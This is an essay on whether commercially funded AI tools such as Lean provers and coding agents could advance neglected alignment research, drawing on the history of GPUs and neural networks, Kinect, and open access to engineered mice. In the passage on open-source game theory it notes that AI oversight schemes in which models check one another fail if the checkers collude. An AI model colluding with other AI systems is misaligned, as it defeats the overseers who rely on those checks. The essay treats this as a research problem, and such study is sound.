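# Can commercial AI progress give neglected alignment research its tools for free?

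## The proposal, the two research agendas and the tools

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend, including systems far more capable than today's. Much of the field studies language models that companies already sell, so those companies have their own reasons to fund it. A few small groups work on mathematical questions that nobody needs to answer to ship a product. An unfashionable agenda is a line of work like this, with few researchers, little money and little standing in the wider field.

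The proposal is that an agenda without customers may still advance if industry builds, for its own reasons, the tools the agenda lacks. Neural networks are the obvious precedent: they were out of favour for years and then gained from graphics cards that video gamers had paid for. Today's candidates are AI systems that prove theorems, write software or help with research. Commercial pull, meaning demand from paying customers, funds their development, and alignment researchers pick up the result. A gain for alignment from AI progress that somebody funded for other ends is a capabilities spillover. (Some writers use the phrase for the reverse, safety work that speeds up AI.)

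Agent foundations and formal verification are good test cases, because both agendas run on proofs and AI systems have become much better at proofs.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are. Its researchers hope to ground the alignment of very capable AI in the answers. Two of their questions:

- Can two programs that read each other's source code end up cooperating when each could gain by cheating?
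- Can an AI system rewrite itself and keep the goals it started with?

The question about the two programs already has some answers. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One such program, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

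When two copies of this program play each other, each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that both cooperate for large enough k, although the circular condition might suggest that both would defect. Their argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic by which a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. Here P is the statement that both copies cooperate. If P has a short enough proof, each copy finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. The system can prove that conditional, so it can prove P, and for large k the proof fits inside the search limit. This matters for alignment because some safety schemes have AI systems check one another, and those schemes fail if the checkers collude.

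Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes his work as reading mathematics books, thinking hard and "trying to formulate and prove theorems". He says he has no use for experiments because the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet. But he also writes that his field is "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones".

A long reply under his post criticises this approach. The commenter objects that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and asks why anyone should trust a theory of agency about future AI models if it doesn't apply to humans or current ones. Altair's example to follow is computability theory, which Alan Turing worked out in the 1930s without running experiments, but the commenter suspects that computation was unusually easy to formalise. Another reader answers that information theory and parts of relativity also began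 with thought and mathematics, and gets the response that physicists then tested their ideas hard. The dispute also matters for tools, because if the hard part is finding the right definitions, a machine that proves theorems becomes useful only after that work is done.

Very few people do this work. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that 67 active organisations employed about 604 full-time equivalents on technical AI safety. His table lists three active groups under agent foundations: Dovetail with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. Those eight people are a little over one percent of the total. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and calls the final figures intuitive guesses. The agent foundations figure is probably too low, since the table mostly lists organisations and has no separate rows for several independent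 researchers.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey from that December, lists eight people in agent foundations but gives no headcount or funder. For related lines of research, it gives figures of one to ten full-time equivalents on "tiling agents" (the question about self-rewriting systems), one to ten on a theory of how minds form concepts, and three on the "learning-theoretic agenda", a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. These add up to between 5 and 23, with some double counting because the same names appear under several headings.

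The largest group, with ten people in McAleese's table, was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. It lost its Agent Foundations team in 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 newsletter* announced that public communication and policy change were now its top priority. In June MIRI (2024) reported that the team would leave at the end of the month. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available. The leadership had considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as an independent group with restricted funding, but decided against both. In August Abram Demski (2024), a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet secured funding.

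Some funding has since returned. Dovetail, which Altair helps to lead, has a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, and advertised ten-week fellowships for 2026 in a group of roughly four. The funding is small and does not depend on customers.

### Formal verification and the proof assistant

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do. For a program that sorts lists, the specification requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. A proof covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to test.

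Formal verification, as an alignment agenda, aims to do the same for AI. An AI system would deliver a piece of code or a machine controller with a proof that it meets a safety specification, given a mathematical model of the world it acts in. Researchers call this guaranteed-safe AI. The *Shallow review* estimates that between 10 and 100 full-time equivalents work on it and lists ARIA and several philanthropic funders, so it is small but much better resourced than agent foundations.

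Verification also has commercial customers. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 post from a formal methods company, points to existing proofs about cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, and to a simpler kind of automated reasoning that runs a billion times a day in Amazon's cloud storage. But these customers want correct software, and it is far from clear how much of what they pay for carries over to proofs about AI systems.

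Both agendas can use a proof assistant, software in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs so that a computer can check them. Lean is the one that AI researchers use most. A very small Lean theorem looks like this:

```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) :
    q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first two lines state that, given two propositions p and q and an assumption h that both are true, "q and p" is true. The last line is the proof. It takes the right half of h, which is a proof of q, and the left half, which is a proof of p, and pairs them in that order.

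The kernel, a small trusted part of Lean, then checks that each piece proves what the statement requires at that point. If the halves were swapped, the kernel would reject the proof because it would have a proof of p where a proof of q is required. The theorems of Duclaux and colleagues have the same form but far longer proofs. One states what DupocBot and a particular opponent play against each other, for every k.

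The kernel checks every proof the same way, whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote it. Proof assistants and AI work well together because a language model can produce a lot of plausible nonsense, and the kernel rejects every proof that fails. The kernel does not check whether the statement was worth proving. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich gives the example that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 is 35.

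### Provers, coding agents and research assistants

An AI theorem prover starts from a formal statement and looks for a proof that the kernel accepts. *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to reason in ordinary mathematical prose and another to write Lean, and Lean's feedback guides further attempts. The system also generates auxiliary lemmas, including special cases of the theorem, which may suggest how to prove it.

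*VALG* (2026), a paper on an AI system for machine learning theory, notes that provers generally take the statement to be proved as fixed and do not decide whether a revised statement would still answer the researcher's original question.

The Galois post shows what this means in practice. Its author installed provers from a couple of recent papers and found that none of them really helped, since proving individual theorems was only one of five things he did when formalising a theory. He also had to think out which concepts and theorems the theory needed, translate them into Lean, break large theorems into lemmas, and work out why Lean had rejected something. A false theorem could send him all the way back to the definitions. (When AI does the translating, researchers call it autoformalization.)

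A coding agent covers more of this list. Coding agents, which companies sell to software developers, are language models that can read and edit files, run programs and carry out tasks in many steps. The Galois author used Anthropic's Claude Code to formalise about half of a 2009 paper on concurrent programs. The agent would write a proof, run Lean, read the error messages and try again. Lean's strictness makes it miserable for people to use, but it gave the agent detailed feedback on each attempt.

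A research assistant useful for agent foundations would help at an even earlier stage, by finding relevant literature, proposing definitions, and noticing when a conjecture misses the point. *VALG* aims at this stage in its own field, when the setup and the theorem are still being worked out. No kernel can check this work, so somebody has to read the proposed definition and decide whether it captures anything.

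The same product can fill more than one of these roles, and a coding agent may well call a prover. The roles differ in the job to be done, and above all in whether a machine can check that it is done.

The Galois post is also the closest thing to a written spillover argument for formal verification. Its author notes that Anthropic did not design or market Claude Code as a theorem-proving tool, and he suspects that its skill came from planning, software engineering and ordinary mathematics. He expects such general tools to overtake much of the specialised work in his field. But he admits that the project probably took longer with the agent than it would have by hand, so his argument rests mostly on how he expects the tools to develop.

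No comparable argument for agent foundations has turned up, though one may exist. The closest is a March 2026 question on the forum LessWrong, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. The asker thinks a "straight AI-assisted shot at theoretical alignment work" is probably worth trying, and has not heard of anyone doing it. There is no mention of who pays for the AI. One researcher replied that when they and a colleague are working, the colleague tries to give a language model some task at least once a day on average. They find the models useful for search and code but almost always useless for anything novel, though they were still testing the newest ones. Duclaux and colleagues do not argue for the proposal either, but they acted on it when they chose Lean partly so that language models could help search for proofs.

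### What "free" can mean

A tool can be free in the sense that someone else paid to develop it, that it costs little to use, or that nobody restricts who may use it. A tool can be free in one sense but not another.

Anyone can download Lean and its source code for free. Its users did not pay for its development, and commercial customers were not the main source of money. The Simons Foundation's account of Lean's growth is mostly about gifts: the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre devoted to Lean, and Simons Foundation International gave $5 million to the nonprofit that now develops it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that without this money it "would be impossible to run". Commercial AI provers therefore write their proofs in software that owes a lot to philanthropy, so industry has not supplied all of the tools.

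Investors and paying customers, by contrast, funded the development of Claude Code. The Galois author put its 2025 price at about $20 a month for something useful and perhaps $100 for the best model, which is very little compared with a researcher's salary. But users rent the tool, and the company can raise the price, change the model or limit what it will do. Prover Agent has public code and runs on small language models, but users have to supply the computers.

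### Four conditions

The proposal makes several claims, and evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for all of them. Splitting the proposal into four conditions helps sort the evidence, though this split does not come from the literature.

- Supply: others pay to build the tool.
- Access: outsiders can get it cheaply.
- Fit: the tool relieves the agenda's bottleneck, the step that limits how fast the research moves.
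- Take-up: people use it in time.

All four conditions have to hold. A superb prover fails on access if the company that built it keeps it to itself. Even a prover that anybody can download fails on fit if researchers are stuck on definitions. Take-up depends partly on headcount and partly on complements, the other things a tool needs to be useful: libraries of existing results, good specifications, and people who know enough Lean to notice when an agent has gone wrong. The Galois author needed his own experience to catch the rare cases where the agent had misunderstood a concept and then built on the mistake.

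For formal verification, supply and access look fairly promising, but it is unclear whether tools for verifying ordinary software can verify the properties that matter in AI. Fit is a bigger problem for agent foundations, if Altair is right that its researchers are still looking for their objects of study. Take-up is also a problem there. MIRI's leaders gave up on the work because they expected too little from it in the time left, and the team was gone before coding agents of the kind Galois tried came on the market.

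## How graphics cards helped neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and sends the total to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. The usual method, backpropagation, starts from the error in the final answer and works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed.

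Backpropagation caused great excitement in the 1980s, but the results were disappointing. Networks with many layers were very difficult to train, and most people in computer vision kept designing their systems by hand. In a new prologue to the 2017 reprint of their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. With hindsight, they write, the networks had needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation". The computation came from chips that industry had developed for games.

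### Why the chips suited the networks

A video game has to calculate the colour of every pixel on the screen many times a second, and it can calculate most of them independently. The chip on a graphics card, called a graphics processing unit (GPU), therefore runs one short program on many pixels at once. A computer's central processor (CPU) is better at running long, varied sequences of instructions but does far fewer calculations at a time.

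The arithmetic of a neural network happens to have the same form. Suppose a layer has N inputs and M units. For a single example, unit i computes

z_i = w_i1·x_1 + w_i2·x_2 + … + w_iN·x_N + b_i

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b_i is a constant. To process L examples together, write the weights as a matrix W with M rows and N columns, and the examples as a matrix X with N rows and L columns. The weighted sums for the whole layer are then the entries of the matrix product WX, plus the constants. There are M × L of these sums and none depends on another, so a chip with enough cores can compute them all at the same time. Backpropagation consists mostly of more products like this. One carries the errors back a layer, and another combines the errors with the inputs to find the change to each weight.

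Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used this correspondence directly. They stored W and X as textures, the images that a game stretches over its objects, and had the card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. The card computed the "colour" of the pixel in row i and column j by multiplying row i of W by column j of X, so the finished picture was the matrix product.

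Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image to look for the same pattern everywhere. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, turned this operation into a matrix multiplication by "unrolling" it, so that each patch of the image that a filter touches becomes a column in a large matrix. Caffe, a later software package for neural networks, uses the same method. Warden (2015), in *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning*, reproduces timings for a network of the 2012 design. When it recognises images, the layers that run as matrix multiplications take 95 percent of the time on a GPU and 89 percent on a CPU. These figures are for using a trained network, but training relies on the same kind of multiplication.

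Other methods suited the cards less well. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) ruled out several, including decision trees, nearest-neighbour search and support vector machines, because these methods fetch data from memory too often. (Support vector machines, then the main rival to neural networks, separate categories with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them.) Neural networks seemed a good match provided that the weights stayed on the card.

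### Eight years from first use to breakthrough

Oh and Jung used a neural network to find text in images by examining an 11-by-11 window around each pixel and deciding whether the pixel belonged to a letter. An ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, an ordinary consumer graphics card, made this about 20 times faster, and nearly nine-tenths of the remaining time went on turning the data into textures. They used the card only to run an existing network, not to train one. Gauntt (2010) describes other early attempts in the survey *Implementing NN on GPU*, including one by Rolfes from the same year as Oh and Jung's.

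Steinkraus and colleagues used graphics cards to train a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They wanted faster training because a handwriting recogniser could take three weeks or more to train. Good cards cost between $200 and $500 because manufacturers made them in huge numbers for consumers. The fastest usable card trained a network with 1,000 hidden units 3.3 times as fast as their basic CPU program, but a network with 200 hidden units only 1.3 times as fast.

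The tests also showed a drawback of using hardware built for another purpose. An ATI card calculated with 24-bit numbers, which were too imprecise for training because many tiny changes to the weights have to add up. The network trained on it made about twice as many errors as one trained on the CPU. A comparable Nvidia card used 32-bit numbers and did not have this problem.

These early gains look even smaller when compared with well-written CPU code. Chellapilla and colleagues sped up their convolutional networks by 3.1 to 4.1 times with a GPU, but they got 2.4 to 3.0 times on the CPU alone by unrolling the convolution and using a good linear algebra library. The GPU was therefore perhaps a third faster than the optimized CPU code. A reader of the literature in 2006 could reasonably have concluded that graphics cards were a minor convenience.

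Graphics cards were also hard to program. Until 2007, researchers had to express every calculation as a drawing operation, as Oh and Jung had done with their rectangle. That year Nvidia released CUDA, a general-purpose programming language for its cards that resembles the widely used language C. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) then reported much larger gains. It compared an Nvidia GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores, with a dual-core CPU running highly optimised code. The card was about 13 times faster on the smallest network and 73 times faster on the largest.

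The largest network in that comparison had 45 million weights. Processing a million examples took about 29 minutes on the card and more than a day on the CPU, and the researchers wanted to use tens of millions of examples. They also cut the training time of a network with about 100 million weights from several weeks to around a day. The published networks they compared this one with had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights.

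They still had to redesign the training procedure around the card. When they multiplied two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 entries, the arithmetic took only 0.5 percent of the time, and copying numbers to and from the card took the rest. They sped up training by keeping the weights on the card throughout and sending the examples in large batches. In the same year, Scherer and Behnke used CUDA to speed up the training of convolutional networks about a hundredfold (*Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, 2009).

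In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues then asked whether the more complicated methods of the previous decade had been necessary. They trained much bigger plain networks with plain backpropagation, and kept generating new training images by slightly distorting the old ones. A GTX 280 graphics card ran the training steps 40 times faster than a CPU. Their best network, with 12 million weights, trained for 114.5 hours, which would have been about half a year at a fortieth of the speed. It misread 0.35 percent of the test digits, against 0.39 and 0.40 percent for the best earlier methods. That improvement was small, only four or five fewer mistakes in 10,000 digits, but it mattered because an old method that many people had dismissed had beaten the newer ones with little more than size and speed.

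Krizhevsky and colleagues changed the field in 2012 with a convolutional network of 60 million weights, which they trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. They entered a variant of it in that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs get five guesses at the main object in a photograph. The variant failed on 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

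Eight years had passed since Oh and Jung's paper, and five since CUDA's release. That is a long wait for research that has to be ready before much more capable AI arrives.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks, which lost this lottery for decades before winning it. She dates backpropagation to 1963, its reinventions to 1976 and 1988, and convolutional networks trained with it to 1989. She attributes the delay mainly to CPUs, which handled large matrix multiplications badly.

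Her best evidence is the special hardware that several groups designed for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s. It was short-lived because every new version needed custom chips and no consumer market existed to pay for them. A next-generation chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Steinkraus and colleagues, one of whom had witnessed or taken part in several such projects, write that dedicated machine-learning hardware is expensive, unreliable and obsolete within a few years, and that it usually ends in "disaster". Gaming cards avoided this because millions of customers paid for each new generation, and old programs ran faster on it.

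This is good evidence for the supply condition, because researchers had tried to pay for the hardware themselves and it hadn't worked. The comparison is imperfect, however. Hooker also says that many parallel computers of that period suited logic programming much better than neural networks, so some would have been unsuitable no matter how much researchers could spend.

Calling the cards a "fluke", as she does, also leaves out the supplier's role. Gamers paid for the chips, but they had no use for a general programming language on a graphics card. Steinkraus and colleagues noted in 2005 that manufacturers had a strong incentive to make their chips useful for more than graphics, and by the time their paper came out, its second author, Ian Buck, was working at Nvidia. So the supplier did part of the work of adapting its cards for researchers, and most of the large speed-ups came after that.

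Hooker's comparison of two image-recognition projects is more relevant to who could afford to train large networks. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network at Google for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. A year later another team, in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs, by Hooker's count. The software also differed, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much the hardware helped. But it suggests that one very rich company could have trained large networks without gaming cards. The cards let a university group with a few hundred dollars try.

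### What the gamers did not pay for

Cheap computation would have done little without algorithms to run on it. The main algorithms were ready by 1989, but the 2012 network also depended on newer techniques. Krizhevsky and colleagues used a simpler formula for the output of each unit, which let a small network learn six times as fast in one test. They also used dropout, then a recent method, which stops a network from merely memorising its examples.

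Someone also had to write the programs. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, a report from the University of Toronto, says its author could find no CUDA code for the general kind of convolution these networks need, only a rumour that students in California had got a hundredfold speed-up. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote their own code and released it publicly.

Data was the largest missing piece. Until shortly before 2012, collections of labelled images held tens of thousands of pictures. ImageNet had more than 15 million in about 22,000 categories. Academics gathered the pictures from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. ImageNet was therefore partly a spillover itself, from the web and Amazon, but academics had to see how to use these resources and assemble the collection. Even the 1.2 million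 images in the contest were too few to train 60 million weights without dropout and many artificially altered copies of the images.

The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, also helped neural networks by giving researchers a shared test. Everyone trained on the same images, and the organisers kept the answers to the 2012 test secret. Vision researchers could still believe that neural networks offered no insight, but they could not easily explain away the gap of eleven percentage points between the winning network and the runner-up. Agent foundations has no comparable contest, and it's hard to see what one would measure.

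Some researchers had also kept working on neural networks for decades. Geoffrey Hinton, who was calling for massively parallel hardware in the early 1980s, co-wrote the 2012 paper three decades later. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) helped keep this small community together. From 2004 it funded a programme on neural computation, led by Hinton and including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, when the subject had little standing. CIFAR-10, the set of small images on which Krizhevsky and colleagues tested some of their techniques, is named after the institute. Other funders paid for much of the work on graphics cards: two American defence agencies supported Raina and colleagues, and a Swiss innovation fund supported Cireşan and colleagues. The researchers' salaries must have cost far more than the cards, which cost a few hundred dollars.

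It's hard to say how much CIFAR's money mattered, because we can't know what would have happened in the 2000s without it. But when graphics cards became easy to program in 2007, experienced people were there to use them.

Neural networks were also less neglected than the usual version of the story suggests. Banks used convolutional networks to read cheques in the 1990s. LeCun and colleagues (1998) found that these networks outperformed every other technique they compared on handwritten digits, and they also discussed complete document-reading systems. Commercial interest continued into the graphics-card period. Patrice Simard, who co-wrote both the 2005 and the 2006 papers, worked at Microsoft Research on handwriting and document recognition. Part of the funding for Cireşan and colleagues came from a company and from a project on filling in forms.

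Neural networks had a few customers, who wanted what the researchers were trying to improve. These customers didn't pay for the graphics chips, but they gave some people a reason to keep working on the networks and to notice when a new chip might help. Formal verification is in a fairly similar position, but agent foundations is not, so the precedent is weaker for agent foundations.

### Ideas that did not fit

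Since 2012, the success of neural networks has also put some research ideas at a disadvantage. Once companies were selling products based on these networks, chip designers optimised their hardware for the operations those products used. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design for computer vision. Ordinary convolutional networks are poor at recognising rotated objects and at representing how an object's parts fit together. Capsule networks are meant to fix both problems with unusual operations such as routing by agreement, in which parts of the network jointly determine where information goes next.

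*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) examines what happens when someone tries to train such a network. According to Hooker's account of their work, the operations run reasonably well on a CPU, but performance "falls off a cliff" on GPUs and other chips built for matrix multiplication. Barham and Isard attribute this to software as well as hardware. To get full speed from the chips, programmers write large, inflexible routines for the most common operations, and programming tools are then built on the assumption that everyone will use those routines. They describe a chain of such assumptions from the chip up to the programming language. A researcher whose idea breaks any of them may lose so much speed that the idea isn't worth testing.

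Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have worked well on different hardware. Hooker acknowledges that this is hard to tell for any idea, which weakens every example of a loser, because an idea that failed for lack of a tool looks much like a bad one. The capsule case still shows that commercial tools can leave an unusual line of research relatively slower, because they speed up only the work close to the commercial mainstream.

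Tools can also keep an idea in favour for too long. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers tried to write down knowledge as logical rules. Hooker argues that this approach owed much of its popularity to LISP and Prolog, two programming languages that handled logic well but made neural networks cumbersome to implement. She thinks the rule-based approach has yet to succeed. If she is right, convenient software helped keep the field working on the wrong problem for decades. Researchers on any agenda run the same risk if they start choosing their questions by what an AI prover can handle.

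### What one success can show

People cite graphics cards because neural networks went on to succeed. The case shows that commercial demand can rescue an unfashionable idea, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. Estimating the frequency would require a list of neglected research areas that received a cheap new tool, including those where little happened and nobody wrote a history.

Support vector machines, the main competitor to neural networks, offer a small comparison. Steinkraus and colleagues had ruled them out for graphics cards in 2005, but Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer (2008), in *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors*, trained them on the cards 9 to 35 times faster than a standard CPU program did. Support vector machines therefore gained a large speed-up from the same hardware before most of the work on deep networks appeared.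 They still lost their lead, so a cheap and fast tool was not enough to keep it.

A likely reason is that neural networks could turn extra computation into better results. In Cireşan and colleagues' experiments, the error fell from 0.49 to 0.35 percent as the networks grew from 1.3 to 12 million weights, though one very deep network did worse than its size would suggest. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they expected to improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Computation was the bottleneck, so once it became cheap, researchers could make the next bit of progress without a new idea.

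Most of the field hadn't known this beforehand. Many researchers had concluded from the failures of the 1980s that training a deep network from scratch was too difficult, when they mainly lacked data and computing power. Researchers in agent foundations say their difficulty is finding the right definitions. They may be wrong about their bottleneck too, and a much faster way of testing definitions might help more than they expect. But neural network researchers could watch an error rate fall as they added computing power, while someone who proves a hundred more theorems about a proposed definition of agency has no comparable measure of whether the definition is improving.

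## Natural experiments on what cheap research tools do to a field

Economists use natural experiments, which are chosen less for their outcomes than the graphics card example was. They look for an event that suddenly made a research tool cheap or open, for reasons outside most researchers' control, and compare the people it affected with similar people it didn't. One such event involved another gaming product, and a second involved laboratory mice.

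### Who used Kinect

In November 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a $150 sensor that let people control games on its Xbox console by moving their bodies. It sold more than eight million units in two months. Researchers who wanted three-dimensional motion data had been paying $10,000 to $20,000 for a camera, and still had to write software to clean up the images and track movement. Kinect did much of that work, so even a novice could use its output.

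Microsoft's Kinect motion sensor at first worked only with the Xbox. *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) describes how a maker of electronics kits offered $1,000 for free software that would connect the sensor to other devices. Microsoft replied that it would work with law enforcement to prevent tampering, and the kit maker doubled the prize to $2,000. A Spanish student who didn't own an Xbox won it a week after the Kinect's launch. Within another ten days, Microsoft had dropped the idea of legal action. Gamers paid for the tool, but researchers got access to it because the kit maker funded a prize and a student wrote the software.

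Furman and Teodoridis used a large database of computer science and electrical engineering papers to compare the four years before the launch with the four years after. Their "specialists" had published on motion sensing before Kinect, and their "newcomers" were established researchers who first did so afterwards. They matched both groups with other researchers who had similar output, numbers of co-authors and ranges of topics before the launch. If the matched researchers show what would have happened without Kinect, its effect is the change in one group minus the change in the other. The average numbers of papers per person per year were:

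| | 2007–2010 | 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Researchers matched to them | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| Newcomers | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| Researchers matched to them | 1.09 | 1.02 |

Kinect raised specialists' output by an estimated 9 percent and newcomers' by an estimated 65 percent, after adjusting for calendar year and career length. Weighting the papers by citations gives similar results, so the extra papers don't seem to have been worse.

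The newcomers' figure is probably too high. Researchers count as newcomers only if they published on motion sensing after the launch, and researchers having a productive few years are more likely to try a new subject, with or without Kinect. The newcomers also published 36 percent more than their matches on everything except motion sensing. Furman and Teodoridis take this as a sign that the tool helped the newcomers' other work too, but a productive few years could also explain it.

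Separate evidence suggests that people entered the field. The share of authors new to the database who published a motion-sensing paper in their first year rose from 1 percent in 2010 (about 1,500 people) to 2.5 percent in 2014 (about 3,000). This count has no comparison group, but the share had barely changed in the three years before Kinect.

### What happened to the specialists

The 9 percent estimate is more reliable because the specialists were selected based on their work before the launch. Although Kinect automated part of their job, those who stayed active published slightly more than the researchers they were matched with. They also covered about 8 percent more topics, and the increases were largest among those who had concentrated most on motion sensing. One specialist moved into methods for diagnosing malaria and identifying tumours. A researcher told Furman and Teodoridis that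 the field's questions had been shifting from how to obtain shape and motion data to how to use them.

However, the main sample includes only people who published both before and after the launch. It excludes any specialist who stopped publishing after Kinect made their skills redundant, so we can't tell from the study whether the tool drove anyone out of the field.

This gap matters because specialists did become less necessary to other people's projects. *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (Teodoridis, 2018) found that the fall in cost reduced teams' need for motion-sensing specialists. It also found that the lower cost brought in specialists from other areas, who joined through researchers with broader knowledge, called generalists. Somebody still had to see that a motion sensor might help with a problem in another field.

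Furman and Teodoridis can't fully separate the effect of Kinect's low price from that of its automation. They think automation mattered more, since a camera was a small part of a specialist laboratory's budget, but they accept that the low price may have encouraged outsiders to experiment. They also note that Kinect got enormous publicity and needed very little adaptation. The gains appeared in the first year after launch, whereas those from graphics cards took eight years.

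### When the barrier was a licence

During the 1990s, DuPont controlled the patents on two kinds of engineered mice. Cre-lox mice let scientists switch a chosen gene on or off in a particular tissue, and Onco mice carry genes that cause cancer. The mice already existed, and the main obstacle to sharing them was DuPont, which required scientists to sign a licence, pay a fee, report on their experiments every year and give the company rights over any resulting commercial product.

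After years of protest from academics, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in 1998 and Onco mice in 1999. Under these agreements, researchers had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research. The Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit that supplies research mice, could breed and distribute Cre-lox mice to companies as well as universities, as Russo reported in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*.

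*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008), a working paper, measured what scientists did with the new freedom. Papers that build on a mouse normally cite the paper that first described it, so the researchers tracked citations to 2,223 of these original papers until 2006. The agreements covered 52 Cre-lox mice and 160 Onco mice, and the comparison group was about 2,400 mice that the agreements did not affect.

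Annual citations to the newly opened mice rose by 24 percent relative to the others. The increase was 17 percent up to 2003 and about 35 percent from 2004 to 2006, so the effect kept growing for years. Most of it came from people and subjects that were new to a given mouse:

- Citations by senior authors who had never cited the mouse before rose by 28 percent, against 11 percent for those who had.
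- Citations with new subject keywords rose by 26 percent, while those with old keywords did not change significantly.
- Citations from new journals rose by 26 percent, against 13 percent from journals that had already published work citing the mouse.

The two agreements also had different effects. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and opening access to them led to more basic research. The Jackson Laboratory had already been willing to supply Onco mice in defiance of DuPont, so the second agreement mostly removed a legal threat, and the increase that followed was in applied research. The working paper reports a 108 percent rise in basic research citing Cre-lox mice. This is hard to reconcile with a 32 percent rise in all their citations, since nearly half of the citations in the sample came from basic journals, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

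The main weakness is that NIH didn't choose these mice at random. Scientists had campaigned for access to them, and interest may have been growing anyway. Murray and colleagues answer that the timing and terms of the agreements surprised almost everyone who later used the mice. Some researchers may also have been sharing mice informally before the agreements, then become more willing to publish the results. Murray and colleagues doubt that scientists would adjust their citations so precisely to the agreements, and the new keywords suggest that at least some of the research was new.

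The finding held up in the version that Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) published eight years later. They again report more new researchers and more varied research, and they find no fall in the creation of new engineered mice. According to Furman and Teodoridis, the paper estimates that research citing the mice increased by 22 to 43 percent. Furman and Teodoridis also cite a study that found a 50 to 125 percent increase in research referring to biological materials that had become available through public collections.

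### AI tools and the range of topics

Motion sensors and mice differ greatly from AI, and the largest study of AI tools in science is less encouraging. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and it identified about 311,000, or 0.75 percent.

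Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues measured this with software that represents each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew equal-sized batches of AI and non-AI papers and compared how widely each batch spread. The typical spread was 4.63 percent smaller for the AI papers, and it was smaller in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

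This study has no sudden event, and scientists chose for themselves whether to use AI. Those who did may have had more money, more ambition or better-connected colleagues. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, still found an advantage for AI users, and concluded that AI itself contributes. That comparison helps, but it can't rule out differences that an early publication record doesn't show.

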